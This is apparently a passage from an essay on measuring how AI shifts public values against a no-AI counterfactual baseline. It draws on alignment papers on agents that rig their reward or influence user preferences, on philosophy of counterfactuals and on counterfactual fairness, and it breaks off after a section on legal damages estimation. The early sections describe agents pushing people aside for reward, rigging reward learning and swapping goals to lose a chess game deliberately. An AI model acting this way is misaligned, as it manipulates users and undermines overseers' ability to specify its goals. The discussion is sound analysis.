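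The paper's example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The redesigned agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the redesigned agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no reason to cause them.

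Farquhar and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate. Their method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even a completely random recommender changed their preferences.

Removing the motive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove. The experiment with AI-written history summaries is weak evidence that a system can move political opinion without any incentive to do so.

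The method also has a measurement problem. When a system acts over more than one step, experiments alone cannot isolate the effects that bypass the delicate part, no matter how many users they include. Researchers must make further assumptions or simulate the whole process, so they rely on a model for how the delicate part would develop naturally.

### Learning values without shaping them

The survey company in the opening example has a related problem, because its product affects the answers it trains on. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general case, in which an agent learns its goal while already acting on it.

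In one example, a child chooses which parent to ask about a career and will become a banker or a doctor depending on the answer. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process "riggable". If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a settled answer, and the process is "uninfluenceable". If each parent is equally likely to say either thing, independently of the other, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot rig the result in advance. The process can still be influenced, because whenever the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

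In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can arrange for its goals to be swapped, so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent gains from the swap because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

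This means that a definition of influence that compares odds can miss some influence. Suppose again that, without AI, acceptance of the privacy trade is equally likely to end at 45 or 57 percent. A system that foresaw which way opinion was heading and always turned it the other way would leave those odds unchanged. Under the 2024 definition it would have no influence, even though it reversed the outcome every time.

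An uninfluenceable process has no such gap, because the goal depends on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. Armstrong and colleagues present a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the method makes the agent's goal depend on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. The survey company would then train its next system on the answers people would have given if the first system had never been released. There would have to be a fact about what those answers would have been, and the company would need some way to estimate it.

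### From one user to a society

All these designs concern a single person or a set of separate users. In a short passage on societal values, Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model "seems easily adaptable" to a collective, with the group's combined preferences replacing one person's.

The definition of influence carries over fairly easily. Let θ be the distribution of views in a society. AI influences public values if it changes the odds of the paths this distribution could take.

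The objectives are harder to transfer because they require a single score for each action, and people in a divided public would score the same action differently. Someone has to choose a rule for combining their views, and that rule affects what counts as a change. Under majority rule, a rise in acceptance from 49 to 51 percent reverses the public's verdict, but a rise from 52 to 60 percent leaves it the same.

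ParetoUD becomes even stricter at this scale. It requires every possible public to find the AI policy at least as good as having no AI. If AI could produce a public that detests it, that public can veto the policy, even if it is very unlikely to exist.

It is also unclear whose inaction should serve as the baseline. Suppose two companies offer assistants in the privacy example, and either assistant alone would raise acceptance from 52 to 60 percent. If either company withdrew its assistant, acceptance would still reach 60 percent because of the other. Neither assistant has influenced the public when measured against its own absence, although together they raised acceptance by 8 points. A company that withheld its product from a random group of users to measure its influence would have the same problem, as well as the usual one that those users live among people who have the product.

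The obvious fix is to define inaction as the absence of all AI systems at once. This recovers the missing 8 points, but the baseline no longer describes an option that any single developer had. A company can choose to do nothing itself, and can test that choice on some of its users, but it cannot choose for a whole society to have no AI.

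## The view that there is no fact about what public values would have been

A company can train its system on the answers people would have given without AI only if such answers exist. Some philosophers doubt that they do. If these philosophers are right, the no-AI baseline has no single value to estimate, however good the data.

The main argument comes from the philosopher Alan Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False*. His simplest case is a coin that nobody ever tosses. He holds that "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is false, because a toss is a chance process and nothing settles how it would have come out.

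### Hájek's argument

Take the world without public chatbots, where the invented figure for acceptance of the privacy trade in 2036 was 52 percent. Applied to that figure, the argument has four steps:

1. If no company had released a public chatbot in 2022, chance events could still have moved opinion on privacy over the next 14 years. The supposition also leaves open details that could have mattered, such as why no company released one.
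2. So acceptance in 2036 might not have been 52 percent.
3. If acceptance might not have been 52 percent, then it is false that it would have been 52 percent.
4. So it is false that 52 percent would have accepted the trade.

The same steps work against 51 percent, 53 percent or any other exact figure.

The third step is the most disputed. David Lewis treated "would" and "might not" claims as opposites, so that exactly one of them is true. Hájek needs only the weaker claim that they can't both be true. He asks readers to try saying that a coin might land tails if tossed, and that it would land heads if tossed. These conflict because the second claim rules out the tails outcome that the first leaves possible.

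One could reply that an outcome would happen if it is probable enough. Hájek answers with a coin that has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads. If that is probable enough, the coin would land heads on any given toss, and so on every one of 100 million tosses. But the chance of that is less than 1 in 10⁴³, and the expected number of tails is 100.

No exact figure for acceptance in 2036 is anywhere near that likely, because small uncertainties add up over the years. Suppose each year has a 95 percent chance of passing without anything unexpected shifting opinion on privacy. The chance of 14 such years in a row is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 percent.

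Hájek's argument also applies to claims that nobody doubts. Quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that a person who jumps will not come down, so he concludes that "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false. He thinks people can still reasonably say such things because they are making only a tiny rounding error from a nearby claim that is true, that the jumper would very probably come down.

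Many readers will think Hájek's argument about jumping has gone wrong somewhere. They can reject his conclusion and still doubt that there is an exact figure for what public opinion would have been after 14 years of a history that never took place, because treating a 52 percent chance as certain is a much larger rounding error than treating a near-certainty that way. How much to doubt it depends on how much chance shapes public values in the long run, which is a question for historians and social scientists.

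### Chance, vagueness and ignorance

People who say "we can't know what the public would have thought" may have any of three problems in mind. Hájek separates two of them with a story from Robert Stalnaker. Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone steals it before they see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, and Tweedledum is sure of tails. One of them is right, although they will never find out which. In another version, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little reason to say that either of them is right, and Hájek says that both are wrong.

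If the thief comes before the toss, there is no result, whereas if the thief comes afterwards, there is a result but we don't know it. A country that lost the results of its 2036 survey would be in the second situation, because a definite share of adults had accepted the trade.

Vagueness would remain even in a world without chance. Hájek imagines a fragile glass with one tough spot on its base. He argues that it is false that the glass would break if someone struck it, because the supposition leaves open where the blow lands, and it might land on the tough spot. The supposition that there were no public chatbots leaves far more open, such as whether the companies' lawyers objected or the technology took longer to work.

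Some theories try to fill such gaps by evaluating counterfactuals at the worlds most like ours, but "most like ours" is vague too. Kit Fine showed in 1975 that it can also pick out the wrong worlds, using an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he pressed it and a short circuit stopped the launch is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war.

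A no-AI baseline could go wrong in the same way. A world without chatbots where acceptance still reached 60 percent in 2036 is more like the real one in that respect than a world where it reached 52. Counting that resemblance would move the baseline toward the observed figure and make AI's influence look small even if it was large.

Lewis responded to Fine by ranking the kinds of resemblance, giving little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts. That removes the reason to favor figures closer to 60 percent. But philosophers have found counterexamples to his ranking, and Michael Morreau has argued that there is no unproblematic way to combine different respects of similarity into one measure. Two reasonable people could weigh the resemblances differently and arrive at 45 and 57 percent.

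| Source of trouble | Example | Is there a definite figure? | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Someone loses the survey results | Yes | More evidence |
| Chance | A data leak happens to come just before an election | No | Nothing, though one can state the odds |
| Vagueness | Nobody has said why there are no chatbots | Not until someone fills in the details | A fuller description of the imagined world |

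Only chance and vagueness threaten determinacy.

### Whether remote possibilities can be ignored

Contextualists hold that the truth of a counterfactual depends on which possibilities are relevant in the conversation. In *Elusive Counterfactuals* (2016), the philosopher Karen Lewis discusses the claim that a vase would have broken if you had dropped it. It is physically possible that the vase would instead have tunnelled safely to China. On her account, the claim can still be true because that possibility is irrelevant in an ordinary conversation.

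Hájek compares this with a host who says at a party that all the beer is in the fridge. If the guests later discuss all the beer in the world, the host can insist that the earlier remark was true. But someone who said "if I were to jump, I would come down" feels pressure to take it back on hearing about quantum tunnelling. Hájek infers that the claim was false all along. He also complains that contextualists haven't explained how context determines which possibilities are relevant.

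Tang (2026), in *反事实怀疑论与联结词语境主义*, tries to supply the explanation by tying relevance to the question under discussion. This may help with the vase, but not with an exact baseline. When the question is what percentage would have accepted the trade, every plausible percentage is relevant, and neither 45 nor 57 percent is as remote as a tunnelling vase. Contextualism does better with coarse questions. If someone asks whether almost everyone would have stopped caring about privacy, a world with 98 percent acceptance may be remote enough to ignore, and the answer "no" can then be true.

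### A definite figure that nobody can name

Another reply relies on conditional excluded middle, the principle that under any supposition, a given outcome either would have happened or would not have. Stalnaker accepts the principle. Lewis and Hájek reject it, and Hájek thinks it is false both that an untossed coin would have landed heads if tossed and that it would not have. If the principle holds, then without chatbots acceptance either would have been 52 percent or would have been something other than 52 percent, which suggests that there is a fact about what it would have been.

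In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, Stefánsson (2017) proposes that there are basic, unobservable facts about what would have happened, which he calls "counterfacts". On this view, either Tweedledee or Tweedledum is right even if the thief came before the toss, and we just don't know which. Hájek rejects counterfacts in *Contra counterfactism*. If counterfacts exist, the baseline is determinate, but researchers must still work with probabilities because they cannot observe them.

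Supervaluation keeps the principle without positing hidden facts. It counts a claim as true if it is true on every admissible way of settling the vagueness, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. Suppose there are three admissible choices for the closest world without chatbots, with acceptance at 45, 52 and 57 percent. Then the claim that acceptance would have been above 50 percent is neither true nor false.

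| Claim about acceptance in 2036 without chatbots | 45% world | 52% world | 57% world | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It would have been 52 percent | False | True | False | Neither |
| Either it would have been 52 percent or it would not | True | True | True | True |
| It would have been at least 50 percent | False | True | True | Neither |
| It would have been below 60 percent | True | True | True | True |
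| It would have been above 60 percent | False | False | False | False |

On every choice, acceptance would also have had some exact figure, though not the same figure each time. All of these figures are below the observed 60 percent, so chatbots raised acceptance, even though there is no fact about how much.

Hájek objects that a coin definitely might land tails, so "it would land heads" is false, not merely unsettled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Kocurek holds that "would" and "might not" cannot both be settled as true, so Hájek's argument shows only that most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled. This dispute matters little for the baseline, because neither view makes it true that 52 percent would have accepted the trade.

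A bigger difficulty is that supervaluation ignores probability. If acceptance is at 61 percent in even one admissible world, however improbable, then it is not true that acceptance would have been below 60 percent. There will almost certainly be such a world once the admissible worlds include every way that 14 years of chance events could have gone.

### A spread in place of a single figure

A counterfactual can say that an outcome would have been probable, and Hájek concedes that such counterfactuals can be true. One of his examples is that if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, very probably nobody else would have. Dorothy Edgington goes further and holds that counterfactuals have no truth values, and that a counterfactual's probability is the probability of the outcome given the supposition.

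One version of this idea uses the objective chances shortly before events ruled the supposition out, which in the privacy example means just before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Each level of acceptance in 2036 then had some chance, conditional on no company releasing a public chatbot. The invented figures below average about 52 percent.

| Acceptance in 2036 without chatbots | Probability |
| --- | --- |
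| Below 45% | 5% |
| 45–50% | 30% |
| 51–54% | 35% |
| 55–58% | 25% |
| Above 58% | 5% |

The baseline is now a range of possible figures, with a 90 percent chance that acceptance without chatbots would have been between 45 and 58 percent. The observed 60 percent is above that range, so it would have been unusual without chatbots. A result of 55 percent in the 2036 survey would not have been unusual, because there was a 30 percent chance of a figure at least that high.

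The number of points due to chatbots also becomes a range. Subtracting 58 and 45 from the observed 60 gives 2 to 15 points. If the observed figure were 55, the range would be −3 to 10, so even the direction of the effect would be unclear.

Acceptance had a 1 in 20 chance of rising above 58 percent without chatbots, so a result that high doesn't prove that they caused it. A researcher who compared 20 unrelated values with their 90 percent ranges would expect about two to fall outside even if chatbots had changed nothing. A result within the range doesn't rule out their influence either, because they may have made high acceptance much more likely while chance events pushed opinion the other way.

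The formal definition of influence avoids this problem by comparing two probabilities. Without chatbots, the chance that a majority would accept the trade is 65 percent. If it is 90 percent with them, then chatbots influenced the public, whatever the 2036 survey finds. But a society goes through 2036 only once, so researchers would have to estimate the probability with chatbots as well as the one without.

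Like a single figure, a spread can't show whether a change was legitimate.

The spread may be less definite than the table suggests. Hájek points out that a vague supposition may not fix the chances. The supposition that no company released a chatbot, for example, leaves the reason open, and low acceptance would have been more likely after a scandal over stolen data than if the technology had failed. Hájek has also argued that free actions may have no chances at all, which would be a problem for a forecast of what millions of people choose to believe. In some cases we can truly say only that a chance lies within some interval, so the 5 percent at the top of the table might have to become "between 2 and 10 percent".

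In practice, researchers would have to estimate the spread, and their estimate would reflect their own ignorance and the vagueness of the imagined world as well as chance. Better evidence and a fuller description of that world could narrow the estimate, but the spread due to chance would remain. The less researchers know, the wider their range, which benefits whoever is being judged. If the range ran from 30 to 75 percent, an observed 60 percent would look ordinary, and so would almost any other effect an AI company's product might have had on opinion.

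## The view that AI cannot be subtracted from a society it pervades

Even if we give odds for acceptance without AI instead of a single figure, we still assume that we could remove AI from a society and ask its people the same questions. Some causes may be too pervasive for this, meaning they are so bound up with a society's institutions and meanings that removing them would change nearly everything else. If AI becomes such a cause, the same survey questions might mean different things in a world without it.

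Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have developed this objection most fully for race and sex. They disagree about whether it makes sense to ask how an employer or an algorithm would have treated someone if their race had been different.

### A prediction that race would not change

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have had the same distribution had that person's protected attribute been different. A protected attribute is one that decisions must not discriminate on, such as race or sex. Let *A* be the attribute and *a* the person's actual value of it, let *X* be everything else on record about the person, and let *U* be background factors that nobody observes. Write Ŷ(*a*′, *U*) for the prediction after setting *A* to *a*′ and recalculating whatever depends on it. The prediction is fair if

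*P*(Ŷ(*a*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(Ŷ(*a*′, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every possible prediction *y* and every other value *a*′. Both sides describe the same person, with the same record and background. Only the right-hand side changes the person's race.

Hiding race from an algorithm isn't enough to make it fair, as one of the paper's examples shows. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race.

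Kusner and colleagues then apply the definition to data on 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. A school wants to predict applicants' first-year grades from their earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The researchers believe that race and sex influence all of these, so the school can't use the raw scores. One of their solutions predicts each score from race and sex alone and keeps only the difference between the prediction and the real score.

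Suppose that race and sex predict an exam score of 34 for one applicant and 38 for another, and that the applicants actually score 37 and 41. Each score is 3 points above the prediction, so the school treats the two results as equal. The model is based on the assumption that each applicant would score 3 points above the prediction whatever their race and sex. On that assumption, the first applicant would have scored 41 with the second's race and sex.

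The researchers' other solution estimates a hidden quantity, the student's "knowledge", which affects all the grades and scores but doesn't depend on race or sex.

| What the prediction uses | Typical error | Fair by the definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 | No |
| Grades and exam score | 0.894 | No |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 | Yes, if the model is right |
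| Differences from predicted scores | 0.918 | Yes, if the model is right |

The fair predictions had errors 5 to 6 percent larger than those of the most accurate one. To check the unfair predictions, the researchers assumed the knowledge model was true and used it to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, but changing sex made little difference because sex had only a weak effect on grades and exam scores in this model.

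The verdicts depend on the causal model, and evidence can do little to show which model is right. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments on every variable. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend treating the untestable parts of a model as conjectures.

### Causes and constituents

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual approach misunderstands race, a problem that better data would not fix. The title refers to a sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. On her constructivist view, race is a set of categories that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices created over centuries, rather than a physical trait. Those categories now affect how people interpret a person's other characteristics.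 If the same school or joke counts differently for two applicants because of their race, they can't be identical except for race.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a test for sex discrimination in which a man and a woman go to a job interview in the same dress. The test fails because a dress means something different on a man than on a woman.

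Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, trace the problem to modularity, the assumption that each mechanism in a causal model can be changed without changing the others. Pearl's method needs this assumption because we can't learn anything about the real world by setting one variable by hand if doing so also changes the other equations.

The main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. In Pearl's diagram, sex affects admission both directly and through choice of department. Changing the applicant's sex while keeping the department the same isolates the direct effect.

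Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that applying to mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. If men and women applied to mathematics in equal numbers, the subject would lose its masculine associations, and being a woman would also mean something slightly different. The diagram holds both meanings fixed while changing the pattern that helps create them.

Their argument depends on the difference between causing something and constituting it, or being part of what makes it what it is. A cause comes before its effect and exists apart from it, as a thrown rock exists apart from the window it breaks, while a constituent neither precedes the thing it constitutes nor exists apart from it. August is by definition part of summer in the northern hemisphere, so it doesn't cause summer. Similarly, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom together are a water molecule, not its cause.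 Removing one of the hydrogen atoms leaves something that is no longer water and has different properties.

Religion is a social example. One Catholic can stop going to Sunday Mass and remain a Catholic. But if all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, Catholicism itself would change. A modular diagram with "Catholic" in one box and "Sunday Mass" in another implies that Catholicism would stay the same.

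They also argue that discrimination would not be a distinctive wrong if race or sex were only a physical trait. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, we would have reason to forbid discrimination on that basis, and attached earlobes would then be more than a physical trait.

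Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would let a programmer change a person's race in a counterfactual. Sceptics hold that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists tie race to social relations that can't be varied one person at a time. A biological theory would allow the change, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject it as scientifically outdated. They want developers to state what they take race to be, and why, before running any counterfactual.

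They also describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. Kusner and colleagues' definition differs slightly, since it keeps fixed only what doesn't depend on race. In the law-school example, the applicant's exam score changes along with race. This answers the charge that the method ignores the consequences of race, but the objection about modularity remains, because the equation that recalculates the score still has race and the score as separate variables.

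### Attempts to keep the causal question

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' argument. Direct racial discrimination requires that race cause worse treatment, and in a causal model only something with modular effects can be a cause. Race is socially constructed, the critics argue, so its effects aren't modular and causal models can't represent racial discrimination.

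This conclusion is hard to reconcile with a well-known experiment. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Most people would say the experiment detected racial discrimination, and it did so by changing only the names.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into elements, some of which researchers can manipulate. A study can expose people to a racial cue, such as a name, or use differences within a racial group to measure the effect of one element. Kusner and colleagues similarly treat a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once.

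Weinberger objects that the bundle does not explain why the experiment works. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records and a survey to choose names that people recognise as Black or white, rather than picking at random from everything associated with race. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which people did not perceive as Black. The name matters as a signal of race, and the experimenter changes it to what it would probably have been if the applicant's race had been different.

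He compares this with art. Society decides that authenticity is valuable, but one can still test whether it raises a painting's price by listing a genuine painting as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer. This test doesn't require turning a forgery into an original.

Weinberger accepts that this method has limits. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with an actress playing Donald Trump and an actor playing Hillary Clinton, each copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton, partly because he smiled so much. But viewers judge smiling differently in men and women, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Then his voice, clothes and jokes might need adjusting too, and soon the comparison would be between two different politicians. Weinberger concludes that cases lie on a spectrum, from those where a single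 signal can be changed alone, as on a résumé, to those where so much would have to change that the causal question no longer makes sense.

Path-specific methods remove only some routes of influence. As Phenomenal World (2019) describes them, an analyst measures the effects of race along each path through a causal diagram and keeps only those along paths considered fair. In Berkeley admissions, the direct effect of sex was roughly zero, since departments accepted men and women at similar rates, and nearly all of the 9-point gap came through choice of department. An analyst who considers that choice fair will find no discrimination, while one who thinks that schools and families had pushed women away from mathematics may count most of the gap as unfair.

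This makes the moral judgement visible, which is better than hiding it in the data. It doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because separating the paths already assumes modularity.

Mossé and colleagues answer more directly. The critics assume that race and its constituents must appear side by side in one model, but Mossé and colleagues put them in two models at different levels of detail. They illustrate this with a bird trained to peck at anything red. In one model red causes pecking, and in a more detailed one crimson or scarlet does. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its shade too, but we can still say that red causes pecking. The two models are consistent as long as every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird.

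Race would then be the coarse description, and names, ancestry, appearance and social position would be its finer-grained constituents. This shows that race can be a cause even though it has constituents. But the models agree only if different ways of changing the constituents have roughly the same effect, and researchers must defend this assumption in each case. They must also decide what counts as a constituent of race, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that normative judgements remain.

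### How AI differs from race

AI is easier to isolate than race because it arrived recently. Racial categories grew up with American institutions over centuries, so there is no earlier United States with the same institutions and no race. By contrast, people had jobs, friends and favourite authors before chatbots, and surveys from before 2022 record what they thought. Places and professions also adopted AI at different speeds, which allows comparisons that race does not, although late adopters still felt some of AI's effects.

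AI is also easier to divide into parts. For example, a company can switch off its writing suggestions but leave its search engine running. The world with silent AI applies the path-specific idea to a whole society by removing only the influence of conversation.

These advantages are greatest soon after AI arrives. By 2036, AI may have become part of the things whose value a survey tries to measure. This problem differs from ordinary causal entanglement, which the invented equation for the privacy example can handle. In that equation, services that demand personal data (*D*) add 5 points whether or not AI is in wide use (*A*). Suppose AI makes people more tolerant of those services, so that they would add only 2 points without it. The modeller can then write

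acceptance = 40 + 5*G* + 10*A* + 2*D* + 3*AD*

where *G* is still the new generation. With AI, acceptance remains 60, and if AI is absent but the services remain, it is 47. AI now changes the strength of another cause, but the equation handles this and modularity survives.

Suppose instead that by 2036 the services that demand personal data are all AI assistants. Then a society can't have the services without AI, and the modeller can't set *A* to 0 while leaving *D* at 1. The left-hand side may have a similar problem. If "giving up privacy for convenience" has come to mean letting an assistant read one's messages, then the 60 percent who accept the trade in the real 2036 are accepting something that people in the society without AI were never offered.

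### Which value questions keep their meaning

A question carries over to a world without chatbots if its words refer to the same acts or relationships there and those acts or relationships have much the same significance. The following hypothetical examples show how much questions vary in this respect.

| Survey question | Does it carry over? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the state execute murderers? | Yes | An execution is the same act in both worlds |
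| May a company sell records of where its customers go? | Yes | The sale is the same, though AI may let buyers learn more from the records |
| Is it acceptable to give up privacy for convenience? | If reworded | The question has to name the data and the service |
| Is it dishonest to sign a speech you didn't write? | In part | Both worlds have human speechwriters, but only one has chatbots that write speeches |
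| Is close friendship essential to a good life? | Not if people count chatbots as friends | The word covers different relationships |
| Should an AI assistant have legal rights? | Only as a hypothetical | People without chatbots have never used one |

AI can still change people's answers to questions that carry over to a society without AI. Biased AI writing suggestions shifted people's opinions on the death penalty, among other topics, and researchers could measure the shift because the question means the same with and without the suggestions. Similarly, if someone objects more strongly to the sale of location records because AI makes the records more revealing, their answer to the same question has changed, and the comparison should count that change.

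Researchers could check the doubtful cases by splitting a survey sample. Suppose a survey asks whether it is wrong to pass on a friend's secret. In 2036, people might pass it on to another person or to an AI assistant, so researchers could ask half of the respondents about each. If the answers match, the difference doesn't affect people's judgement, just as the shade of red doesn't matter to the bird, and the general question can be compared across worlds. If the answers differ, only the question about telling another person has a counterpart in a world without assistants.

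Narrowing a question doesn't always preserve its meaning. When most people wrote letters by hand, a handwritten letter was an ordinary letter. Today it suggests special care, so someone who treasures handwritten letters values something that few people had reason to notice before typewriters. In the same way, readers in 2036 might prize novels written without AI. In a world without AI, every novel would be written that way, so readers couldn't prefer these novels to others.

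A change in what people mean by "friendship" can distort a measurement of how AI has affected its value. Suppose that without chatbots, 80 percent of people in 2036 would have called close friendship essential to a good life. In the real 2036, 80 percent also say so, but a quarter of them think a chatbot would be enough. If the survey specifies human friends, only 60 percent agree. AI therefore appears to have had no effect when the survey asks about friends in general, but to have caused a fall of 20 points when it asks about human friends. To choose between these results, researchers have to decide whether a chatbot can be a friend. That is a question about values, and AI may have influenced how people answer it.

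Researchers can find out whether the word "friend" has changed its meaning by describing a woman who talks to a program every evening and asking respondents whether she has a friend. If far more people say yes in 2036 than in 2022, the meaning has widened. This check is possible because researchers could ask people in 2022 who had never used a chatbot. It can't show what the word would have meant in 2036 without AI, since words also change for other reasons, as "friend" did when social networks began using it for contacts.

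Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest a different counterfactual for categories, asking how a category's meaning would change if its constituents changed. Here, that would mean asking how people would understand friendship if chatbots had never been available. A historian or anthropologist might answer this well, but the answer would describe friendship rather than give a percentage to subtract from 80.

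The no-AI baseline is also hard to apply to one of the changes it was supposed to detect. Großmann worried that contact with AI might make people more willing to accept systems that act on their own. People in a world without chatbots could still say what they thought of such systems, but they would know them mainly from films and novels. Their answers might differ from those of the real 2036 public either because AI had shifted the public's values or because the public had learned what the systems are like.

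## The view that an approximate reconstruction is good enough

On the practical view, researchers should accept a rough estimate of what people would have valued without AI, just as courts regularly accept rough estimates when they award money. When companies have secretly agreed to keep prices high, a court must decide what their customers would have paid without the agreement. The court settles on a figure even though, if Hájek is right, there may be no exact price that the companies would have charged.

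Lawyers call the imagined world the but-for world, since it is the world as it would have been but for the unlawful act. Allen, Brain and Lacerda (2025), in *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages*, define damages as the difference between the plaintiff's economic position in that world and the plaintiff's actual position. In a price-fixing case the plaintiff, the person who sues, is often a customer who paid too much. The formula is then short:

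damages = (actual price − but-for price) × units bought

If customers bought a million units at $12 and would otherwise have paid $10, the damages are $2 million. Receipts show the $12 and the million units, so the parties dispute the $10. Each dollar of error in that figure changes the award by $1 million.

### Four ways to estimate a price nobody charged

Suppose the companies fixed prices in one region, while other companies sold the same product in a neighbouring region.

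| Region | Price before the agreement | Price during the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price-fixing region | $9.00 | $12.00 |
| Neighbouring region | $7.50 | $8.50 |

A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier price in the same region. If nothing else would have changed the price, the but-for price is $9 and damages are $3 million. Experts rarely assume that, so they usually fit a regression, an equation that relates past prices to costs, demand and other factors, and use it to predict prices during the agreement.

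The accuracy of the prediction depends on which factors the expert includes. Allen and colleagues give the example of bad news about a product's effects on health, which would have lowered its price during the agreement. An expert who leaves out the news will set the but-for price too high and the damages too low. If two manufacturers merged just before the agreement began, leaving out the merger has the opposite effect, because the expert blames the agreement for a price rise that the merger caused.

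Adding a factor can also cause an error if the agreement affected it. Companies that restrict their output buy less raw material, which may change its price. An expert who then puts the actual price into the equation is not using the price that would have existed without the agreement. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. In the privacy example, a researcher might adjust for the spread of online services that demand personal data. If AI helped those services spread, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researcher wanted to measure.

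A yardstick comparison uses the price in another market during the same period. The neighbouring region's price of $8.50 gives damages of $3.5 million, assuming the two regions would have had the same price without the agreement. Their prices differed before the agreement, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

The difference-in-differences method makes the weaker assumption that prices would have risen by the same amount in both regions without the agreement, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Prices rose by $3 in the price-fixing region and by $1 next door, so under this assumption the agreement added $2 and the but-for price is $10. The method also assumes that the agreement didn't affect the neighbouring market. If high prices sent customers across the border and pushed up prices there too, the method will underestimate the damages.

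In a simulation, the expert builds a model of how companies set prices and runs it without the agreement, so no comparison market is needed. Suppose two companies can each make the product for $6 a unit. Customers buy a million units at $12, and the number falls steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $18. Companies that maximise their joint profit will charge $12. If each instead chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given, the price is $10. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to $6.

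| Method | But-for price | Damages | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before-and-after, unadjusted | $9.00 | $3 million | Nothing else would have changed the price |
| Yardstick | $8.50 | $3.5 million | The two regions would have had the same price |
| Difference-in-differences | $10.00 | $2 million | Prices would have risen equally in both regions |
| Simulation, companies choose output | $10.00 | $2 million | The model describes how the companies would have competed |
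| Simulation, companies undercut each other | $6.00 | $6 million | The model describes how the companies would have competed |

The assumptions behind these estimates are specific enough to investigate, which helps the practical view even though the largest estimate is three times the smallest. An expert can check whether prices in the two regions moved together for ten years before the agreement, and whether these companies had a history of undercutting each other. Some figures in the table deserve more trust than others, and a court can hear evidence about which deserves the most.

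Reconstruction gets harder when more of the but-for world is unknown. A company that its competitors drove out of a market sues for lost profits, and its expert has to estimate three quantities instead of one. With *P* for price, *C* for average cost and *Q* for units sold, Allen and colleagues give the damages as

*D* = (*P* − *C*) × *Q* in the but-for world − (*P* − *C*) × *Q* in the actual world

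Suppose the company actually sold 60,000 units at $11 that cost it $8 each, for a profit of $180,000. The expert estimates that without the exclusion it would have sold 100,000 units at $10 that cost $7 each, for a profit of $300,000, so the estimated loss is $120,000. If the sales estimate is 20,000 units too high, the true loss is only $60,000, and an error of a fifth of the estimated sales has doubled the award.

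### What replaces the unlawful act

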